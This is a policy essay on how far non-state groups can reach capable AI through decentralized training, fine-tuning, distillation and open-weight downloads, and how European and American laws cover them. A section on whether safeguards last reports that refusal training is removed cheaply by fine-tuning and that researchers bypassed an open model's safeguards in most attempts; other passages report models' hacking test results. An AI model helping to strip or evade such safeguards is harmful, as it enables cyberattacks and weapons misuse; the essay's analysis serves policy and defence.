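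In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. Radar Digital gives METR's plausible range for this speed-up as four to ten times. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell by 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it.

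A curve of loss against time cannot separate better methods from more chips. If better methods caused all of the steep stretch, the figures in the table would be too slow, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers another explanation. gw points out that OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then used two years of research and unused compute at once, at about the date the curve bends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On gw's account, the steep stretch comes from this backlog, so it would be a mistake to extend it for several years.

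Progress on broader measures of ability did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long run of output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, so it would not capture this difference.

It also leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. So a group could improve an old base model a good deal without any new pretraining. Reinforcement learning is also the easiest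 part of training to spread over the internet.

### A fixed ability and a moving frontier

Falling costs bring today's abilities within reach, but they do not by themselves let anyone catch up, because the frontier companies use better methods too and buy more chips as well. Ho and colleagues' scale gives a rough idea of the difference. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year. With compute held constant, better methods alone were worth about 0.3. A group that never bought another chip but always used the latest methods would therefore fall behind by about 0.25 units each year, or roughly five and a half months of frontier progress. To keep pace it would have to multiply its compute by

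$$\exp\left(\frac{0.55-0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 4.5$$

every year, which is close to the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI finds in frontier training compute.

Whether a government should worry about a group reaching a fixed level of ability or about the gap between the group and the AI companies depends on the harm it has in mind. If a certain level of skill in biology is enough to help somebody make a weapon, the group will reach that level sooner or later, however far ahead the companies are. If the harm is an attack on systems that newer AI also defends, the gap may matter more.

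Spending more may also fail to produce a much better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' better methods. This is encouraging for a small group with very good researchers, but few such groups exist.

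### How training over the internet works

A group that cannot afford its own cluster might still borrow enough chips from many owners. The main obstacle is the speed of their connections.

In ordinary training, many chips hold a copy of the same model and share out each batch of text. Each chip works out a gradient, a list with one number for every parameter showing which way to adjust it. The chips then average their gradients, update the model and start on the next batch. Engineers call this data parallelism. The chips have to exchange a list as long as the model itself after every batch, so with N parameters the exchange takes about

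$$t = \frac{2 \times N \times \text{bits per number}}{\text{connection speed}}.$$

The factor of two is there because each machine must both send and receive. Epoch AI calculates the exchange time for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per number, each exchange takes about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take around 5,000 years. For each exchange to take under ten minutes, the model could have no more than about 600 million parameters.

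Researchers have found several ways to shrink this problem, and most of them can work together.

The most important way to reduce traffic between sites is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own text for a while, and then the sites combine their accumulated changes. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so training differs slightly from the ordinary kind. In the researchers' tests, though, sites could take up to 500 steps alone with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates every 100 steps, so its machines worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes on the exchange.

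The drift gets worse as more sites join. Experiments by Charles and colleagues in 2025, which Epoch AI cites, found that going from one site to eight did as much damage as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for n sites is

$$1.5^{\log_8 n} \approx n^{0.195},$$

which gives about 1.7× for the 17 or so participants in an average round of Covenant-72B and about 6× for 10,000. The first of these is a modest stretch beyond the experiments. The second goes more than a thousand times past the largest number of sites in them, and Epoch AI itself calls the calculation naive. The real penalty could be far worse at that scale, or somebody could find a way to reduce it.

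Sites can also send smaller messages. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 8, as INTELLECT-1 did, cuts the message to a quarter of its size, and some methods go down to 4 bits. Researchers have tried single bits too, though not yet in a large run. Another option is for a site to send only the biggest changes, or a random selection. It keeps a running total of what it left out and adds this to later messages, so small changes are still sent eventually. Covenant-72B combined this kind of compression with infrequent exchange. Sites can also send the model one piece at a time while training continues, so that the chips spend less time waiting.

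Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 could have trained a model eight times larger over the same connections by rounding the changes to 4 bits and sending a quarter of them. A larger model also needs more text, so training it would take about 64 times as much compute. Sending updates during training might allow the model to double in size again, which would increase compute another fourfold. With all of these methods, the run would use about 1.5e25 FLOP, or six times what Marin used. No run has yet combined them all at that scale, and some may interfere with each other.

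Pluralis splits a model between machines by giving each a few consecutive layers, and each machine passes its results along. The machines must communicate constantly, which is a problem over slow connections, but less of one for larger models. When layers get wider, the traffic between machines grows in proportion to the width, while the arithmetic inside the layers grows with the square of the width, so each machine spends a smaller share of its time waiting. Pluralis also compresses what passes between machines by up to 100 times. Other researchers have split mixture-of-experts models by putting different experts on different machines.

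Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines much better. Most of the work is producing attempts at problems, which a machine can do alone, sending back only text. Its copy of the model can be a few versions out of date, usually two to five, without much harm. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open model, and called the result INTELLECT-2. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

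Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place, which suggests that it still found a single cluster more convenient when it could get one. Using scattered machines also does not solve Marin's other difficulty, the shortage of good public problems to train models on.

### Private fibre and home broadband

Frontier companies also spread training over several sites because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Reports sometimes confuse this with training over the internet. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

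The difference is the speed of the connection. Epoch AI has designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of private optical fibre. Each link carries 6 petabits a second, a hundred million times the speed of the home connection in the DeepSeek example. After every batch, the sites could exchange complete updates for a 72-trillion-parameter model in under a quarter of a second, so they would not need DiLoCo and would avoid its penalty. In the worst case, a 100-day run would take 105 days.

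The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, under 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. But no volunteer network could afford them, and they would not help people whose computers are in their homes. A good business connection, at 10 gigabits a second, can pass on the updates within a second only for a model of up to about 560 million parameters.

A company's multi-site run is also easy to find, because laying the fibre requires permits and digging up roadsides for thousands of kilometres. Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, according to Dylan Patel, an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the same outlet that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even one spread over many sites. That seems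 right for companies, but it doesn't address the concern about volunteers, who need neither the sites nor the fibre.

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that the internet was too slow and unreliable for the volunteers' version to work at frontier scale. By December of that year, Epoch AI had published a more hopeful view, that the engineering is strictly harder than in a data centre but bandwidth is unlikely to be what limits these runs any time soon. The later success of Covenant-72B, which had seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, gives this view some support. However, its participants used data-centre chips, so it is little evidence that home computers could do the same.

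### How large a network could get

Epoch AI thinks that the limit on internet training is the number of chips people will contribute. In December 2025 it found that Grok 4 had used about a thousand times as much compute as the largest internet training runs, which used 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP. The biggest active network, which trained Covenant-72B, had about a three-hundredth of the computing speed of a leading data centre.

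But the largest internet training runs had become 600,000 times bigger since 2020, growing about 20× a year, compared with 5× for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that if both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, in the middle of 2031.

The early part of that growth was fast because it started from almost nothing, so Epoch AI looked for signs of where it might stop. One is the total stock of chips. The largest data centre held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing, and owners probably leave many of the other chips idle for long periods. This shows that enough chips exist, but not that their owners would lend them.

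Folding@home, a protein-simulation project, is evidence of how much computing power people will lend for free. At its peak, volunteers supplied 2.43e18 FLOP a second, which over 100 days would come to about 2e25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. This estimate is generous because many of the computers had too little memory to be much use for training a language model, and their owners were helping medical research. A religious or political movement might have equally devoted members, but it would have fewer of them.

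Bitcoin shows that thousands of strangers will buy specialised hardware if a network pays them reliably. Its miners run about $30 billion worth of equipment. These machines are useless for AI because they can do only one kind of calculation, but the same money would pay for a data centre drawing about a gigawatt and a training run of about 3e27 FLOP, larger than any known today. A training network would have to raise the money to pay its contributors by selling access to its model or attracting investors in its currency, and Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor suggests how fragile such an arrangement can be.

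Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that fast growth could last three to six years. Those figures are not very consistent, because at 20× a year a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Even with a 5,000-fold increase, the networks would reach their ceiling of about 3e27 FLOP in late 2028, when a frontier growing at 5× a year would be near 5e28. They would still be more than tenfold behind, before any penalty for having thousands of sites. This calculation supports Epoch AI's main conclusion, that such networks will not catch up this decade, rather more strongly than its own account does.

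The one large run since then, Covenant-72B in March 2026, also suggests slower growth. It used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, which is growth of about 5× a year. Frontier compute is growing at the same rate, so the gap would never close if both continued. But two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a single wealthy backer could change this suddenly, as Marin's did for conventional training.

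Extending a growth rate is a reasonable way to work out what volunteers would need to catch up: tens of billions of dollars' worth of suitable chips, reliable payment, and a training method that works across thousands of sites. It cannot predict whether anyone will provide these things, and it is even less reliable when people respond to the forecast. For example, a government that banned large training runs would give independent groups a new reason to pool their chips, but would also scare off some of the businesses that now supply them.

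The two trends matter most in combination. A network as large as Folding@home at its peak, spread over 10,000 sites, could supply 2e25 FLOP. After the sixfold penalty, that would be worth about 3.3e24 FLOP in a data centre. To match a model that now takes 1e26, the network would need a thirtyfold improvement in methods, which takes about three years at 3× a year, two years at 6× and ten months at 60×. No such network exists yet, and the improved methods would have to be public by then. But the network could match some of the models that leading companies released in 2026 without catching up with the frontier. For this reason, Epoch AI expects internet training runs to trail the frontier by a moderate distance. It concludes that these runs limit how small a model a government can hope to regulate if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres.

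## What a group can do with models that are already public

A group that just wants a capable model would do better to download one than to wait for volunteer networks to grow. *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, for free under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated its overall ability about equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, despite its donated computing, will probably trail the best open models by about a year.

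### Fine-tuning and distillation

How much cheaper fine-tuning is than pretraining depends mostly on how much text each stage uses. Suppose a group wants Marin 535B to answer according to its doctrine, and writes or generates 50,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, which makes 100 million tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND applies to both stages, and N is the same in both, so it cancels out:

$$\frac{C_{\text{pretraining}}}{C_{\text{fine-tuning}}} = \frac{18 \times 10^{12}}{100 \times 10^{6}} = 180{,}000$$

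| | Pretraining Marin 535B | Fine-tuning Marin 535B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 18 trillion | 100 million |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.5e24 | 1.4e19 |
| H100-hours, at the rate in the European Commission's example | 1.4 million | 8 |
| Cost, at the price per operation Magic paid | $6 million | $35 |

A real project would cost more than $35. The weights take up about 1.07 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the group would have to rent at least 14 H100s just to hold them, and its first attempts would probably give poor results. But even a hundred attempts would cost only $3,500 at this rate.

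Fine-tuning on this scale mostly changes how a model behaves. Making it more capable takes much more training, though no new pretraining. Z.ai built GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the stages after pretraining. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 could in principle have tried the same thing, but without Z.ai's researchers, chips and practice problems.

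The leading open models were pretrained with roughly twice Marin's total compute, judging by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI puts Z.ai's GLM-4.7 at 4.4e24 FLOP and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 5.8e24. Much of these companies' lead therefore probably comes from better data and later training, and a group that downloads the weights gets the benefit of both for free.

Distillation requires examples from a stronger model. Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5 is $25 per million tokens of output, so 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each would cost $250. The large American companies forbid customers to train competing models this way and close accounts they catch doing it. The Republican chairs of two US House committees nonetheless wrote in a November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that major Chinese developers had covertly harvested outputs from American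 models on a large scale. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect that GLM-5.2 was trained on such outputs, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios.

How much distillation explains is disputed. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as doubting that distillation can account for Moonshot's later Kimi K3, even though OpenAI has good reason to complain about copying. Dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a test on ten simulated break-ins in which GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. If the allegation is true, a distilled model can outperform the original at particular tasks when its developer adds other training, though a small group would find that extra training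 harder than the copying.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap in months. They take an open model released on date D and find the earliest date T on which any closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, had reached the same score:

$$\text{gap} = D - T$$

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this to an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the method cannot predict how long an open model will take to get there. The gap also widens every day until the next strong open release, so figures taken on release day are flattering.

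Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag for open models of three months as of October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026, using its own index. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 implies a lag of about six months. The post *How far behind are open models?* gives a longer estimate, based on 17 tests. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions. The most likely reason for the difference is that some developers train on public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate for a group using a model for its own task. The same post dates the smallest gap to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1.

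The most careful measurements concern hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated company networks. One network requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In that network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are a better guide to relative skill than to what these models could do to a well-run bank.

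Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models differ. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that its score on Epoch AI's index matches where closed models stood in about February 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted it because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's researchers place GLM-5.3 later than that. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview's. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives their count as 50 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a free rival being seen as dangerous, but both findings may be right, because Anthropic's count covers one skill and Epoch AI's index combines several.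 In a third test, by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

A group can probably download a model four to ten months behind the best closed models on sale. Running it requires data-centre chips. The delay is longer for people with only a gaming computer, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of any given date within a year.

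### Whether safeguards last

A company that runs its own model can watch what customers do, block dangerous requests with separate filters and ban repeat offenders. None of these protections applies when a group runs downloaded weights itself. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. More fine-tuning can undo it. The House chairs put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing, which fits the estimate for Marin above.

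Often an attacker would not need to retrain the model. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. AISI, which sells no rival product, also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests on open models. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open models.

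Several teams have tried to build protection that survives retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, tested one of the more promising ideas, which is to keep dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on text that automatic filters had stripped of material related to biological weapons. The filtered models still resisted attempts to teach them this material after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier protections, added after pretraining, rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

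This is a large improvement, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. The experiment also does not show how well the models would resist a well-funded group, because 300 million tokens is a tiny fraction of their pretraining data.

Training data also has to be filtered before pretraining, so filtering depends on developers' willingness to do it. It suits biology better than hacking, because a model trained without information about software flaws would write poor code, and most customers pay for coding. A government could require filtering from developers under its authority, but it can't add filtering to GLM-5.3, which is already public.

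### Why release cannot be undone

Barnett argues that a government has to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, because controlling the model afterwards is far harder. The finished model needs only a few chips to run, so monitoring large data centres would no longer be enough. The weights of the leading open models fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. One person with a home upload speed of 60 megabits a second could send a full copy in about a day and a half.

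Deleting the weights does not solve the problem either, even if their owner is sincere. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions, and Barnett points out that nobody has a way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. The authorities might still stop the weights from spreading if only a few organisations hold them, but they cannot do so once thousands of strangers have downloaded them.

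The part about copies seems right, but how much it matters depends on the type of harm. A hacking model loses some of its value as defenders fix the flaws it can find, so a copy from 2026 may be a minor nuisance in 2030. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would stay dangerous for much longer, because defences against disease improve slowly and unevenly.

### What governments can still control

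Most people get open models from a few hosting sites, the largest being Hugging Face. A government could order these sites to take a model down, which would deter casual users but do little about copies people already have. Hugging Face blocked downloads of Kilcher's 4chan model in 2022, but by then other people had copies.

Cloud providers have more leverage over the biggest models. Tunguz (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would need about 18 H100s, and few people own that many. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues, as summarised in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, that weights achieve little without the computing and software needed to use them well. But an order for 18 chips is routine for a cloud company, and the provider couldn't tell a fraud gang from a start-up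 without looking at what the model was writing. The monitoring scheme by Heim and colleagues deliberately avoids that kind of inspection.

Penalties for harmful use work best on businesses that the authorities can find and that have something to lose. A criminal gang already faces prison for fraud or extortion, so a further offence of using a banned model would add little unless it let the police step in earlier.

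The remaining option is to strengthen defences. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations months before any comparable public model existed, and Fasano and colleagues say those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for such preparation. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wants the debate to move beyond keeping frontier models away from attackers.

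A large software company can make good use of a few months' warning, but many organisations are slower. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot.

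There is not much evidence yet of how bad the damage will be. The House chairs point to South Korea, where intruders breached several large banks and other financial institutions within days in the autumn of 2026. Public reports said the attacker had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. According to Blanco, Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. The two accounts don't conflict, since they concern different models. Victims also rarely learn which model an attacker used, and a month is very little time to find out.

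None of these measures can recall a model once it is public, so the publisher's decision to release it matters most. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave defenders a little notice but did not do much for the model's safety, judging by how easily Fasano and colleagues got round the controls in September.

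### The case for open release

Some research is possible only with a model's weights. AISI, which has given some of the most detailed warnings about open models, uses such models in its own safety work. O'Brien and colleagues could test their filtering only because they were free to retrain the resulting models. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. *When guardrails go wrong* argues that the incident proves openness makes technology safer, because more people can examine it. This argument works well for ordinary open-source software, because developers can fix the flaws they learn about and most users will install the fix. It is weaker for models, because the people most likely to misuse one will keep the old version.

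Open models also hold down prices. AISI calculates that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek's open model V4-Pro. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that the leading American developers or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every few months. They may sincerely fear misuse, but a ban would also remove their cheapest competitors.

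Perhaps the best argument for open models is independence. The Miami Herald reported that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable 5 on national security grounds. A hospital in Brazil that had built its systems on Fable 5 would have lost them through a decision it had no say in. No government can do that to somebody who holds the weights of GLM-5.2. This independence makes open models attractive to researchers, small countries and religious movements alike, and a government that wants to restrain any of them has to give it up.

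### American firms and Chinese models

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of that order. The United States had kept its most capable hacking model from foreigners, but soon anyone, including Americans, could download GLM-5.2, which some testers ranked close to the US model at finding software flaws. Z.ai was on a US trade blacklist at the time, but the list restricts what Americans may export to the company and does not restrict their downloads from it.

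The House chairs' investigation shows how far such models had spread by November. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company's assistant, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run, and thought replacing one could take six months. Both companies said they had no contract with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, and Airbnb runs the models on servers in the United States, so there was no shipment or payment for the authorities to block.

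These are large, law-abiding companies that answered the committees' letters. The chairs still found much of their use of the models hard to track, because a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Finding a small group that does not want to cooperate would be even harder.

The report is a political document that compares Chinese AI to Huawei's telephone equipment. China's state-run Global Times dismissed the inquiry as politically driven and likely to raise costs for American firms. Part of the evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check all of it. But the companies' own account of what they use is strong evidence for the narrower claim that American restrictions on American models did not determine which models Americans could get.

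Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and a list of the models each product contains. Contractors would probably comply with both, but neither would stop a private group from downloading a model. The chairs also want the country to build open models that are good and cheap enough to win customers back. This might well reduce American dependence on China, but it would also give every non-state group another strong model to start from.

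Rivalry between the two states therefore pushes both towards release, and what an American group can download depends largely on decisions in China. Within about a month, CAISI found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. All three came from two Chinese companies. According to the House chairs, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Doing so would limit what Americans can download more effectively than anything the committees have proposed, but it would not remove the copies already on American servers.

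## What national laws reach, and how they have been enforced

No government had to approve Marin's 535-billion-parameter run. The laws now in force on large models cover it lightly or not at all, because legislators wanted to regulate the biggest companies and set thresholds to spare universities, start-ups and hobbyists. The run used 2.5e24 FLOP, among the largest totals any non-profit has reached, which makes it a convenient test case for each law.

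### Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts general-purpose models into two classes. Developers of models in the lower class, which starts at roughly 1e23 FLOP, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training text. Above 1e25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer must then also notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can move a smaller model into the higher class because of its abilities or number of users.

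Developers who publish a model's weights and architecture under a free licence are exempt from the first two basic duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. European law would therefore require Marin to have a copyright policy and to summarise its training text, and it already publishes far more about that text than the law requires. A volunteer project might have no duties, since the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

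The rules are even looser for people who alter an existing model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if the new training uses more than a third of the original compute. For Marin's model, that threshold is about 8e23 FLOP, roughly 60,000 times the 1.4e19 FLOP estimated earlier for fine-tuning it to follow a religious or political doctrine. The Act does ban some uses regardless of who built the model, such as deliberately manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm.

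Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model. A fine of €15 million would ruin most non-profits, but it would not deter a network with no legal owner. A withdrawal order does not remove copies that people already have.

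The Commission also depends on developers to report their compute truthfully. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Anyone can calculate Marin's compute from its published figures, but a secretive group would publish none. The Commission's AI Office, which had about 125 staff in 2025 for all its work, would first have to learn that the group existed.

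### American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 1e26 FLOP. They must publish a report when they release the model, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Fines run up to $1 million per violation.

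New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Illinois legislature has passed a similar bill, SB 315.

None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a model, and none covers a training run of 2.5e24 FLOP. Reaching California's threshold would cost about $250 million at the price per operation that Magic paid. A non-profit that raised that sum would have to provide the basic reports but probably not the safety plan, which applies only to "large" developers. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the state laws use revenue only to decide which developers count as "large". A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have exempted any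 developer with revenue below $50 million entirely, so a network with almost no income could have trained a model of any size without reporting to the federal government.

One California law, AB 2013, does apply to Marin. It requires developers to post a summary of their training data and has no size threshold, so open-source projects must also comply, as the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) points out. The FAQ comes from the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote the June draft, which would have overridden AB 2013 and limited such reporting to frontier companies. Lawmakers from both parties thus treated the one rule that applied to small developers as a burden to remove. This is understandable, since most small developers are harmless and a summary of training data would not stop a dangerous one.

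### Bills in Congress

The federal government already delays the release of some models without a statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. That summer OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had then given "the green light for a broad launch". A volunteer network has much less reason to agree to such a request than OpenAI, which has a head office, government customers and a great deal to lose from a dispute with the White House.

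*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The oldest bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. Trahan has since revised it without the formal support of its original Republican co-author. The July version, summarised in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), sets three tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a model with more than 1e26 FLOP must publish reports and disclose incidents. Developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and taken in more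 than $50 million, need a safety plan and a yearly audit. Those with $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue must also hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety continuously. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, counts roughly five companies in the top tier.

The July version also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The first suspension can last up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of 90 days. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations are crimes. But this power covers only models above 1e26 FLOP, so a non-profit with a model at 2.5e24 FLOP could not receive such an order, however dangerous the model was.

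That gap would probably widen. The bill, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The regulator would also have to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The July text would already not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

Experts disagree about which way to move such thresholds. Ansari cites researchers who want the EU to raise its threshold tenfold, to 1e26, while Anthropic has advised regulators to lower theirs to 1e25. Raising a threshold exempts developers whose models no longer stand out, while lowering it keeps models of a given ability covered as training gets cheaper. The legal research group LawAI, in *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expects any compute threshold to become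 obsolete but still prefers one, combined with other measures, to a test based on the developer's size. It mainly asks that officials be able to update the definition quickly. The FRONTIER Act's one-way power would prevent officials from updating it in the direction that matters for small groups.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican published as a discussion draft the day before, goes further. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources that go into them, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Commerce Secretary could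 issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

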